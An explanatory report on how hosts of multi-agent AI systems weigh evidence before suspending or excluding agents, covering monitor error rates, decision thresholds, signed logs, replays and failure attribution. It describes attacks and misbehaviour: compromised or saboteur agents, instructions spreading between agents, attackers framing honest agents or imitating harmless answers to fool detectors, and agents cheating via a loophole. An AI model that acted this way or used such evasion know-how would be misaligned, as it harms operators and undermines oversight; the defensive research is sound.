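Canale and Soulis tested this on 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, including the three twins. Two rules based on behaviour each flagged four of the harmless workloads: all three twins and a routine software installation. A detector that also checked the identity of the service at the other end of the connection flagged none of them, and it caught each of the 12 agents in most of its runs.

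The test was small and used a single computer. A detector that wrongly flags 28% of harmless workloads on average would still flag none of the nine about one time in 20. An earlier version of the identity-based detector flagged one of the nine before Canale and Soulis changed its rules. They accept that a more sophisticated behavioural detector might separate real agents from ordinary software, for instance by the timing of their traffic.

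Two agents in a marketplace might each send 40 equal payments to new accounts within an hour. One is compromised and is emptying its operator's balance, while the other is paying 40 new suppliers. Because the payments look the same, asking each operator what it instructed its agent to do can give the host information that a better monitor could not, although a dishonest operator might forge its records.

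An honest agent can also stand out because it knows something the others do not. Brito and Baquero point out that a specialist may be an outlier because it alone saw a piece of evidence. AgentXposed is vulnerable to this problem because its interrogating model is instructed to explore patterns of disagreement with the consensus. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, an agent's honesty rating fell after it argued against the accepted answer to a history question. That agent was a saboteur, but an honest agent with better information would also have disagreed. Unfamiliar tasks cause similar trouble. AcMAS performed worse on them until Xu and colleagues gave it examples of normal behaviour on those tasks, and 50 to 100 were enough.

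Sometimes a flagged agent did behave badly, but another agent helped to provoke it. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied agents that traded and exchanged emails. Receiving a misaligned email was associated with 1.65 times higher odds of sending one. The odds were still 1.42 times higher when the researchers compared each agent only with itself, so the pattern was not simply due to bad agents dealing with other bad agents. A host that reads only the flagged message may remove the agent that replied and keep the one that started the exchange. Someone could also provoke or imitate bad behaviour to frame an honest agent.

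### What removal costs the group

The harm from a false flag also depends on how much the system needs the removed agent, which error rates don't measure. In Brito and Baquero's teams, 10 of 21 correct answers depended on a single specialist, and removing that specialist made the answer wrong. Agents in a marketplace may be easier to replace, but one halfway through a contract could be just as hard to do without.

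Removing an agent can keep its team from finishing tasks, even when the flag is right. Xu and colleagues used AcMAS on teams of five agents with separate roles, such as finding documents and writing the final answer. The teams finished 98% of their tasks when AcMAS corrected the internal activations of flagged agents, but only 68% when it isolated the same agents. A task counted as finished if the team produced an answer, whether or not it was correct.

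Xie and colleagues tested removal and redirection on saboteurs that promoted inferior answers. To redirect an agent, the system poses as the client and reminds the agent of its role and task over several messages. Removal worked better on knowledge and arithmetic questions, where it raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points in several set-ups. On programming tasks, removing the saboteur made the team less accurate than keeping it, while redirection raised accuracy by 2–4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that programming benefits from having more agents. Redirection also does less harm to an honest agent, which only has to read a few unnecessary reminders, but it would be a poor response to an agent doing serious damage, such as emptying a bank account.

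Even a warning can do damage if it is wrong. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) measured the effect of a monitor inserting a remark expressing doubt into a model's reasoning. The remark helped the model correct real errors but also led it to abandon sound reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, the warnings improved overall accuracy only if at least 56% of them were right, or 59% if the model also had to rethink its work. The example monitor, whose warnings are right 31% of the time, would have made this model less accurate. The break-even point for removing an agent would be different because it depends on how much harm a bad agent can do, which affects the standard of proof.

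### How a host can measure its own monitor

Because published rates transfer poorly, a host needs to estimate its own. It can do this by investigating a random sample of flags, using evidence other than the monitor's score. If 31 of 100 flagged agents turn out to be at fault, the precision is about 31%, give or take 9 percentage points. The host can then use the total number of flags to calculate the false positive rate. If there are 288 flags, 69% of them is about 198 honest agents, or 2% of the 9,900 honest agents.

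Misses are harder to measure. In the example, only 10 of the 9,712 unflagged agents are at fault, so investigating 1,000 of them at random would turn up about one. OpenAI compared its monitor's flags with employee reports and found that the monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. This check takes little work, but it cannot reveal misbehaviour that employees also failed to notice. A host can instead plant test agents with known faults and count how many the monitor catches, although the result may not hold for kinds of fault it did not plant.

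## What evidence should justify removal

A flag from the example monitor is right 31% of the time, which may be enough to justify some measures but not others. The standard of proof should rise with the harm a mistake would cause.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that an agent is at fault, H the harm of acting against an honest agent, and L the harm of sparing one at fault. Acting does an expected harm of (1 − p)H, and sparing the agent does an expected harm of pL. The host should act when pL > (1 − p)H, which is the same as

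p > H / (H + L)

The legal scholar John Kaplan derived an equivalent rule for trials in 1968. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, close to the usual standard in civil lawsuits. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If that makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%.

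In the earlier marketplace example, an honest operator lost $240 when its agent was offline for a day. Suppose that loss counts as one unit of harm, and an agent at fault does 20 units of harm in a day if it stays connected. For a one-day suspension, H is 1 and L is 20, so the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

The alternative to exclusion is usually a supervised return, for example with a low spending limit and a person approving large payments. Suppose a bad agent would still do 20 units of harm under supervision before anyone stopped it. Exclusion costs an honest operator 40 units if it needs 40 days to build a replacement and win back its customers. The threshold is then 40/60, or 67%. If exclusion instead keeps the operator out for two years, the threshold is much higher:

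| Measure | H | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day suspension | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Exclusion, with a replacement working after 40 days | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Exclusion that keeps the operator out for two years | 730 | 20 | 97% |

A single flag that is 31% likely to be right justifies the suspension but neither form of exclusion. Whether it justifies even the suspension depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 agents were at fault, a flag would be right 4% of the time, and the host should look for more evidence before disconnecting anyone.

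The formula is reliable only if its inputs are accurate, and the host chooses them even though the operator bears H. A host that sets L at 20 when it is really 2 will suspend agents at 4.8%, when the correct threshold is 33%, just above what one flag provides. It helps if the host publishes its estimates so operators can dispute them before a case arises.

Another objection is that the formula treats evidence about a group as proof against a member. If the host learns that 70% of the agents built from one template are at fault, it could exclude all of them, including the honest 30%, without examining what any of them did. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar case in 1977, in which 501 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo got in without paying and the organiser sues one at random. Many people think the organiser should lose, although the odds slightly favour its claim. One practical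 problem with this kind of removal is that an honest operator cannot avoid it by behaving well. Evidence about a group may be enough for a short suspension, but an exclusion should rest at least partly on the agent's own conduct.

### Adding a second check

The host can meet a higher threshold by combining evidence. After one flag, the odds of fault are 45 to 99. A second flag, from an independent check with the same error rates, multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 45 again, raising them to about 20 to 1, a 95% probability of fault.

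Counting gives the same result. The first check flags 90 bad agents and 198 honest ones. The second flags 81 of those 90 and about four of the 198, so 81 of the 85 agents flagged twice, or about 95%, are bad. That is enough for the exclusion with a 67% threshold, but not for the two-year exclusion of an operator.

The second check can also clear agents. About 203 agents fail the first check but pass the second, and nine of them (4.4%) are at fault. That rate is just below the threshold for suspension, so the host should reconnect the group.

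All of this assumes that the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Two monitors built on the same language model share its training and its errors. If one flags an honest agent because of its payment format, the other probably will too, even if their instructions differ. Suppose the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false flags. It then flags 99 of the 198 honest agents along with 81 of the 90 bad ones, so an agent flagged twice has only a 45% chance of being at fault. For that chance to reach 67%, the second monitor must repeat no more than about a fifth of the first one's false flags.

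A host can measure this overlap by running the second monitor on agents whose flags an investigation has shown to be false. Monitors from different companies may still share errors if they read the same misleading transcript. A check that uses other information, such as the operator's signed instructions, is more likely to be independent.

### Checking an agent continually

A rule such as "exclude after two flags" would remove 26% of honest agents within 50 checks if the monitor's errors were independent. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running total of the evidence and counting clean checks in the agent's favour. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s.

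The host starts each agent's score at 1. A flag multiplies the score by 0.90/0.02 = 45, and a clean check multiplies it by 0.10/0.98, or about 0.10. The odds that an agent is at fault start at 1 to 99 and must rise to 2 to 1 to meet the 67% threshold, so the host can exclude the agent when its score reaches 198. Two flags in a row are enough, but two flags among 50 checks are not, because the clean checks lower the score.

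For an honest agent, the average multiplier at each check is 0.02 × 45 + 0.98 × (0.10/0.98) = 1, so its score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 198 chance of ever holding $198. At most 0.5% of honest agents, or 50 in the marketplace, would therefore ever reach the limit, even if the host checked them for years.

The guarantee fails if the monitor's false positive rate is higher than the host thinks. At a true rate of 4%, the average multiplier for an honest agent is 1.9, and the score favours guilt too often. A cautious host would use the upper end of its estimate of the false positive rate. It should also count repeated flags with the same cause only once.

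The simple test also assumes that an agent is either at fault from the start or never at fault. After 20 clean checks, an agent's score is so low that it would take 14 flags in a row to reach 198, which is far too slow if an attacker has just taken over the agent. Ewan Page's CUSUM test, from 1954, shortens this delay by never letting the score fall below 1. But every honest agent will then eventually reach the limit by chance, and the host can only make this rare. With a limit of one million, which takes about four flags close together to reach, an honest agent goes at least a million checks on average before a false alarm. If the host checks 9,900 honest agents 50 times a day, that still allows up to one false alarm every two days. CUSUM is therefore better suited to triggering suspensions than exclusions.

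### Ranking the evidence

Strong evidence is evidence that an honest agent would almost never produce. By that measure, the kinds of evidence a host is likely to have rank roughly as follows:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records that show a broken rule | that the holder of a key did a particular act | no information about why |
| Reproduced behaviour | what causes the agent to do it | the test may differ from the original situation |
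| Monitor scores | that the conduct resembles known faults | false flags, especially at low base rates |
| Peers' testimony | that another agent reports a fault | the peer may be mistaken or have a motive |
| The agent's own account | where to look for other evidence | the model or an attacker may have made it up |

The ranking is a guide and may not fit every case. For example, when a peer hands over a signed message, the host has a signed record as well as the peer's testimony, and can check the message without trusting the peer.

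### Proof from signed records

Research on distributed computing offers a standard of proof that needs no estimate of probability. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system for networks of computers, called nodes, whose owners do not trust one another. It works in four steps:

1. Every node keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash.
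2. The sender of a message signs its latest hash, and the receiver returns a signed acknowledgement. Each now holds proof that the other logged the message.
3. Other nodes, called witnesses, collect the signed hashes and check that they all fit one log. A node that shows different logs to different partners gives itself away.
4. The witnesses replay the logged inputs through a trusted copy of the node's software. If its outputs differ from those in the log, the node has broken the protocol, and anyone can verify the proof.

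In one of the paper's examples, a server with 10 units of storage promises eight to one client and five to another. Each promise looks valid to the client that receives it, but the two signed promises together prove the server's fault. Signed promises would also prove fault if a marketplace agent sold the same hours of work twice.

PeerReview treats silence differently from a proven breach. A node that does not answer a message becomes "suspected", and the others can stop dealing with it until it replies. Only a node with verifiable proof against it becomes "exposed". Under the system's accuracy property, no correct node is ever exposed or stays suspected forever. A correct node can always answer a false accusation, either by acknowledging the message it supposedly ignored or by producing the part of its log that links two hashes it signed. An accuser would have to forge a signature to demand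 anything a correct node lacks. Dishonest witnesses cannot fabricate proof of a fault, although they can hide a real one.

These guarantees are hard to transfer to AI agents because replaying a log works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a mismatch between the replay and the log would not prove that the operator had changed anything. As an alternative, Haeberlen and colleagues describe CATS, a storage system that checks logs against written rules. A marketplace host could check logs this way for rules with exact conditions, such as bans on selling the same item twice or exceeding a spending limit the operator has signed.

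Assigning witnesses to each agent need not take too many resources. If 1% of the 10,000 agents are dishonest, guaranteeing every agent at least one honest witness would require 100 witnesses per agent. If the host accepts a 1% chance that some agent has only dishonest witnesses, the formula in *PeerReview* requires only three per agent.

### Proof of the act, not the aim

A signed record shows what an agent did, but it can expose misconduct only when the agent broke a written rule. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a storage network that lets members declare how much space they will contribute. A member that declares zero defeats the purpose of the network but breaks no rule, so no log can expose it. Nor can a log expose the sellers' agents that push up prices by matching one another's increases, unless the marketplace has a rule against it. Logs also cannot establish that an outside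 input was true. If a faulty weather station reports a gale during a light breeze and signs the report, its log can still show nothing wrong.

Even when a breach is certain, it may not have been malicious. On Ethereum, a proof-of-stake blockchain, participants called validators put down a deposit and take turns proposing blocks of transactions and voting on them. A validator that signs two different blocks for the same turn loses part of its deposit and its place in the network. The two signatures fully prove the breach, but an honest operator can cause it by running a backup server with the same key. If both machines are online, each may sign its own block.

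Ethereum penalizes a validator according to how many others were caught in the surrounding weeks, without investigating what the operator intended. An isolated offender loses a small part of its deposit, while a group holding about a third of all deposits can lose everything. An attack on the network needs many validators, so a lone breach is more likely to be an accident. The rule is imperfect because a bad software update could make many honest validators fail at once.

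The comparison holds for marketplace rules that a properly working agent never has a reason to break, but not for a rule against fraud, where intent is part of the offence. The comparison also shows that p in the threshold formula must be the probability that the agent will do harm if it returns. Proof that an agent sold the same item twice justifies a suspension, but if the cause was a duplicated key and the operator has removed the copy, the chance of another breach may be far below 67%.

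### Reproducing the behaviour

The host can test why an agent did something by rerunning it without the suspected cause. Suppose an agent sent 40 payments to new accounts after reading a supplier's web page. The host restores the agent to its state just before the payments, removes the page from its context, and lets it continue. If the agent no longer sends the payments, the page probably caused them and the agent was compromised. If it still sends them, the host should look at the operator's instructions or the model itself.

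Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about why an agent failed should be tested by rerunning the task with the suspected cause changed. Someone who reads only the finished transcript cannot tell whether an event caused the failure or merely accompanied it. In a collection of agent safety tests, responses from online services delivered the harmful content in 85% of 9,199 successful attacks. However, 85% of the tests that could be classified used service responses, so the first figure does not show that these responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data could not show a difference between service responses and local files. A marketplace host would make a similar mistake if it blamed a payment service for appearing in most flags when most agents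 use that service.

Replays can mislead too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. All five copies started from the same wrong position, so their agreement was no evidence that they matched the original run. Saving the position removed every difference.

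This experiment used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the differences never changed the final result of a task. Its main lesson for a host is to compare an unaltered replay with the original run before drawing conclusions from an altered one. Exact replay may be impossible for a model that runs on a provider's servers, but the investigator can run the altered and unaltered versions many times and compare how often the payments occur.

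The host must also restore the agent's environment to its state before the flagged behavior. If the 40 payments have already emptied the account, the agent may make no payments in the replay only because it has no money left. In an open marketplace the operator controls the agent, so a replay needs either the operator's cooperation or a neutral party with access to the model.

### Blaming one agent for a group's failure

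When a job shared by several agents fails, the host has to work out which agent caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. They usually look for the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and the agent that took it. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, established the task using failed runs labelled by people. The best method tested at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

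Results have improved considerably since then, as the table shows. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested its method on natural failures from Who&When and on runs into which researchers had inserted an error, including runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents with separate roles. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for the task and tested it on TracerTraj, a set of failed runs in coding, maths and other agent work.

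| Method | Failed runs | Source | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | natural, hand-built teams | Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE | natural, automatically built teams | Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE | inserted errors, Magentic-One | Guo and colleagues | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues | 54.3% | 32.7% |
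| Gemini-3.1-Flash, prompted | TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues | 62.0% | 23.3% |

BLADE examines how agents use information from one another. In one failed run, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. Another agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Tracing the information to its source would lead back to the program, which was correct. BLADE therefore uses a model to judge whether each agent used its source faithfully, passed on an existing error or introduced a new one. It then reviews the whole run again before assigning blame.

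That last step matters because many errors have little effect on the outcome. In the Magentic-One runs, decisions in which BLADE found a new error were the decisive ones 59.5% of the time, compared with 9.8% for other decisions. In the natural failures, the figures were 11.9% and 5.2%, so a host that excluded every agent caught making a mistake would usually exclude one that had not caused the failure.

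Inserted errors are useful for testing because researchers know where they are. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then adding one error. But an inserted error can be easier to spot than a natural one, and a natural failure may have no single culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several reasonable perspectives on attribution and combines annotations instead of looking for one decisive step.

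*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it changes the outcome when the run is replayed. It notes that an effective intervention need not target the earliest cause. For example, a more careful inspector might have caught a supplier's error, but that doesn't mean the inspector should be removed.

On natural failures, even the best method in the table identifies the wrong agent in at least a third of cases. It also requires knowing that something went wrong, and the agent it identifies may have made an honest mistake. The host can use attribution to decide whose logs to examine first, but attribution alone is too weak to justify removal.

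### From suspicion to a finding

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a defence against instructions that spread from agent to agent, uses a monitor's scores to decide where to look and judges harm separately. It first scores each agent's responses in every round. Starting from the highest scores, an inspecting model follows messages and memory through the system and maps the suspected spread. A language model then tests this map as a hypothesis, examining each point to decide whether the agent's state there is harmful. If so, it records the kind of harm and whether the source was a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself.

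PropGuard does not mark an agent as compromised if it has a high score but no harmful state. It corrects the earliest harmful states and reruns the work that depended on them. In one set of tests using misleading prompts, the team of agents withstood 83% of attacks with the full system, 77% when PropGuard cut off the sources instead of repairing them, 75% without the separate diagnosis, and 55% with no defence.

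The same tests show that removing agents on weak evidence can be worse than having no defence. Yan and colleagues also tried a version of AgentXposed, the interrogation method described earlier, that removes every agent it judges malicious. On maths questions passed along a chain of agents, 38% of agents ended up compromised, compared with 25% with no defence. PropGuard reduced the figure to 8%. But its inspecting model learned from simulated attacks, and PropGuard reads agents' memories and tool results, which an operator in an open marketplace may refuse to share.

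Testimony from peers is weaker evidence than a flag from a good monitor because the host rarely knows how often peers are wrong. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that in reputation systems, a coalition of faulty nodes can denounce a correct one. Ten complaints are little better evidence than one if the same agent or the same forum post prompted all of them. A host should use complaints to decide what to investigate, and ask each complainant for the messages its claim is based on.

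An agent asked to review its own record may also repeat its mistakes with confidence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that showed models the same false statement with different labels. The models openly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the label attributed it to a user, a tool or a memory than when the label attributed it to their own earlier thinking. An agent's account can still be useful if it leads to something the host can verify. For example, if an agent explains 40 unusual payments by naming 40 new suppliers, the host can look for an invoice from each one.

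### When the host and operator dispute attribution

A dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity in August 2025 shows how different kinds of evidence can support different parts of an accusation. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, had received complaints that Perplexity, an AI search company, was reading pages whose owners had blocked it. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes the investigation. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, added a robots.txt file asking automated visitors to stay away, and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, the answers still contained details of their content.

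Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was using a hidden crawler alongside its declared one, and that the hidden crawler posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and kept changing its network addresses. It used machine learning and network signals to attribute 3 to 6 million requests a day to the hidden crawler, on top of 20 to 25 million from the declared one. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to block the hidden traffic. For comparison, it ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read the robots.txt file and stopped.

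Perplexity denied that the hidden traffic was its own. In a post quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, it said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service with many unrelated users. Perplexity put its own use of the service at under 45,000 requests a day, at most 1.5% of the traffic in question. Perplexity also accused Cloudflare of either seeking publicity or being technically incompetent, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search fight*.

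Cloudflare's test on the new domains is stronger evidence than its claim about millions of requests. The test reproduced the behaviour, and a page that no search engine knew about is unlikely to reach Perplexity's answers by accident. The claim about millions of requests depends on a fingerprint, which is a kind of monitor score. If Perplexity used BrowserBase, its requests could look just like those of the service's other customers. Both companies could be partly right if Perplexity reached the test pages through a hidden route while most of the traffic belonged to others.

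Cloudflare and Perplexity also disagreed about the rule. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt. Perplexity argued that a bot fetching a page for a person should have the same access as that person. Better evidence about who sent the traffic would not settle that disagreement. Cloudflare could have delisted Perplexity for using an undeclared crawler, whatever the volume, and the test results would have been enough to support that charge.

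Signatures would help resolve part of this kind of dispute. Cloudflare reports that ChatGPT's agent signs its web requests using a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. A valid signature ties a request to the holder of a key, but an unsigned request could come from anyone, including a company that signs its other requests, so a host would still need tests like Cloudflare's.

### Keeping the records

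All of these methods depend on preserved records. In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed common rules for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would preserve prompts, records of agents' steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. They would send a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. An incident would be reportable whatever the agent intended, even if it believed it was in a simulation. An Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. The draft offers no legal protection to companies that report, which could discourage them from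 recording embarrassing details.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. These researchers would need full transcripts and the ability to run the models involved to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

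A marketplace host can keep less than METR asks for, but it should save enough for someone else to test its conclusion. For each removal, it should keep its record of the flag together with the signed messages, the agent's recent inputs and outputs, and any settings needed for a replay. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months, although a signed proof of a breach stays valid after the host deletes the rest. Where the DSA's complaint rules apply, the host should keep the full record until the complaint period has ended and any complaint is resolved.

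## How honest agents are framed

A host with complete records can still blame the wrong agent if someone has arranged the evidence. A competing operator might frame an agent to take over its customers, and an attacker might frame one to divert attention from another agent they control.

In the example marketplace, weak evidence can get an honest agent suspended. Evidence that the host considers five times as likely to come from a bad agent as from an honest one crosses the 4.8% threshold for a one-day suspension. Crossing the 67% threshold for exclusion takes evidence that the host considers 198 times as likely to come from a bad agent, so someone who wants to harm a rival may settle for repeated suspensions, which cost the rival $240 a day.

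### Coordinated accusation

Several agents can discredit another by attacking whatever it says. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this targeted suppression in *GroupGuard*. They gave teams of five agents, two of them attackers, up to three rounds to answer questions on general knowledge, maths or programming. The attackers could read the public conversation but could not see the others' private instructions or alter the record. In every round, they challenged the target, cited impressive-sounding research against it and supported everyone else, so that the agent making the final decision would discount the target's views.

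The attack misled the teams into wrong answers on 43–51% of questions on average, depending on the language model. Two attackers working independently misled them on 27–47%. These figures measure damage to the team's work. Tao and colleagues did not test how often the attack would get the target removed.

Their defence, also called GroupGuard, has three stages:

1. An auditor model labels each message as support, questioning or information, and maps who supports and who questions whom. It treats an agent as a victim if the agent receives unusually many challenges, its share of supportive messages drops sharply, and most of the challenges come from a few sources. Those sources become suspects.
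2. The suspects answer multiple-choice questions about situations at work, such as a colleague criticising their schedule. Thanking the colleague scores 0.1, and gathering teammates to rebut the criticism scores 1.0.
3. If the answers point to malice, GroupGuard permanently blocks the suspect's outgoing messages.

Under targeted suppression, 71–87% of the agents GroupGuard flagged as attackers were attackers, and it caught 75–93% of all attackers. It did worst on programming, where 29% of the agents it flagged were honest. Each team of five had two attackers, which implies that GroupGuard wrongly flagged about 9–20% of honest agents. At the same error rates, if 1% of agents were attackers, as in the marketplace, only 4–9% of the agents it flagged would be attackers.

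Honest agents that have caught a cheat behave much like attackers, because both groups challenge one agent and stop supporting it. GroupGuard relies on its questions to tell the two apart, but the questions test how an agent reacts to criticism, not whether its accusations are true. An attacker that recognised the test could choose the polite answers, and Tao and colleagues accept that attackers may learn to imitate harmless behaviour. A host should also check the accusation, for example by running the code the accusers say is broken.

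### Carrying out another agent's harmful act

An attacker can also get an honest agent to cause harm. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with no central controller, where each agent does part of a task and passes the rest to another. In its threat model, the attacker may act through an honest agent so that anyone tracing the harm to its immediate source blames that agent instead of the attacker.

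In one of the attacks Laws and colleagues tested, a malicious agent told an honest agent to give the user a wrong answer. The agents worked in teams of four, and each held part of the information needed. Among tasks that reached the attacker and that the team would otherwise have got right, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and 91% with Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker model. It sometimes failed because the honest agent noticed the falsehood and answered correctly.

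The honest agent may also have permissions the attacker lacks. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that attackers can manipulate one agent into carrying out privileged operations for another. They add that an approval screen may show the first agent's stated purpose but hide the payment a second agent makes. A host that checks only the payment log will find the second agent's name.

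To trace responsibility, Laws and colleagues keep a signed record of the whole task. Each message states what work the sender did and what it passed on, and a hash chain protects the earlier steps, as in PeerReview. An auditor checks the signatures and hashes. A language model then reads the task each agent received, what it did, and what it asked the next agent to do. When the attacker told an honest agent to give a wrong answer, the auditor named the attacker 99% of the time.

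The auditor's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. When told to look for an adversary trying to cause wrong answers, raise costs or steal information, it named the attacker 96% of the time on average across seven of the attacks. The average was 64% when it was told to identify who made the mistake, with instructions adapted from the Who&When benchmark. With those instructions, it named the attacker only 14% of the time in an attack where the attacker asked an honest agent to reveal its stored memories.

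None of these figures measures how often the auditor would accuse an honest agent when there had been no attack. Its instructions state that exactly one agent is an adversary, and require it to name one even if none is obviously malicious. If a marketplace order failed because of an ambiguous date, the auditor would still have to accuse an agent. A host should allow such an auditor to answer "nobody", and should test it on ordinary failures before relying on it.

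### Impersonation

An attacker can also act in the target's name. Laws and colleagues tested an attack that changes, deletes or invents entries in the record of completed work. They used it to produce wrong answers, but the same edits could make an honest agent appear to have made a mistake. Signatures prevent this as long as each key stays secret and belongs to the agent it is supposed to identify. If someone steals a key, the signed record will incriminate the key's owner, and a forged key may be enough to get an honest agent's credential revoked.

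Signatures don't always show which agent is at fault. If an agent rejects a message and says the signature is invalid, the auditor cannot tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying, so Laws and colleagues blame both. This happened in four of their 13 attacks. Across all 13, the auditor's list of suspects included the attacker 98% of the time, but its average precision was 83%.

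Laws and colleagues expect uncertainty about which agent in a dispute is malicious to shrink as disputes accumulate. A malicious agent that has disputes with 20 different partners will stand out, because each partner has only one. But this assumes that malicious agents do not collude. If ten agents each falsely report one bad message from the same honest agent, that agent has ten disputes and each accuser has one, so the honest agent stands out instead.

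### Manipulated peer ratings

Some defences use agents' opinions of one another to find attackers, which gives attackers a reason to manipulate those opinions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, tested this on their own method, BPD. Agents comment on one another's answers, and a separate language model scores each exchange as agreement (1), neutral (0) or disagreement (−1). BPD then works backwards from the team's final answer. Agents whose last answer matches it start with a score of 1, and the others with −1. The score of an earlier contribution is

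Sᵢ = (1/k) Σ gᵢⱼSⱼ

where k is the number of agents that received it, gᵢⱼ is the agreement score for receiver j, and Sⱼ is that receiver's own score. BPD averages each agent's scores over the rounds, and blocks the messages of any agent whose average differs from the others' by 1.5 or more on average.

If four agents average 1 and the fifth averages −1, the fifth differs from the rest by 2 and BPD blocks it, whether it is the attacker or the only agent with the right answer.

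Wu and colleagues tested two attacks on the ratings. In one, compromised agents reversed scores, turning disagreement into agreement and vice versa. In the other, attackers knew the scoring method, the network and their neighbours' current scores, and could mix right and wrong answers to avoid detection. The table shows the results for teams of equals and for teams in which advisers reviewed the others' answers.

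| Test | Correct answers, equals | Correct answers, with advisers | Attackers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, no defence | 76% | 79% | – |
| Ordinary attack, BPD | 86% | 87% | 91–93% |
| Reversed scores, BPD | 84% | 85% | not reported |
| Attackers that knew the method, BPD | 83% | 85% | 81–82% |

The teams' answers held up well, partly because BPD also isolates agents that are "easily misled" and pass on errors. Wu and colleagues found that this protects the team even when BPD misses the attacker. It should worry honest operators, though, because a gullible agent may need repair but is not malicious. The tests do not show how easily attackers could get a chosen honest agent blocked, because the attackers were trying to spoil answers and hide themselves. Forged ratings in a lasting reputation score could do more harm, since they would follow the agent to its next job.

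### Agent hotlines

Accusations can also come from outside the marketplace. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (September 2026) reported on two hotlines through which AI agents can report other agents. One belongs to Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research and one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Agents report to it by writing their message into the web address they request, so even an agent that can only read web pages can use it. *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* (Сизов, 2026) says the other hotline also accepts reports from people. An agent can file a report there with a single command, without a browser or an email account, and can choose to make it public.

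These methods make reporting easy but do little to show who sent a report. Greenblatt asks people not to use the first hotline, but a person can request a web address as easily as an agent can. Greenblatt also publishes cryptographic keys, which let a sender encrypt a message and check that a signed reply is genuine, but they don't verify who the sender is. To authenticate a report, a host would need the reporting agent to sign it with a key that the host can link to an operator. The signature would prove who made the accusation, but not that the accusation is true.

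Some reports of misconduct will be true. Сизов describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on maths problems and cheating spread after one of them found a loophole. About a quarter of the agents opposed the cheats by checking fake proofs, warning others and complaining to the organisers. By the end, 24 agents were reporting misconduct and 14 were cheating.

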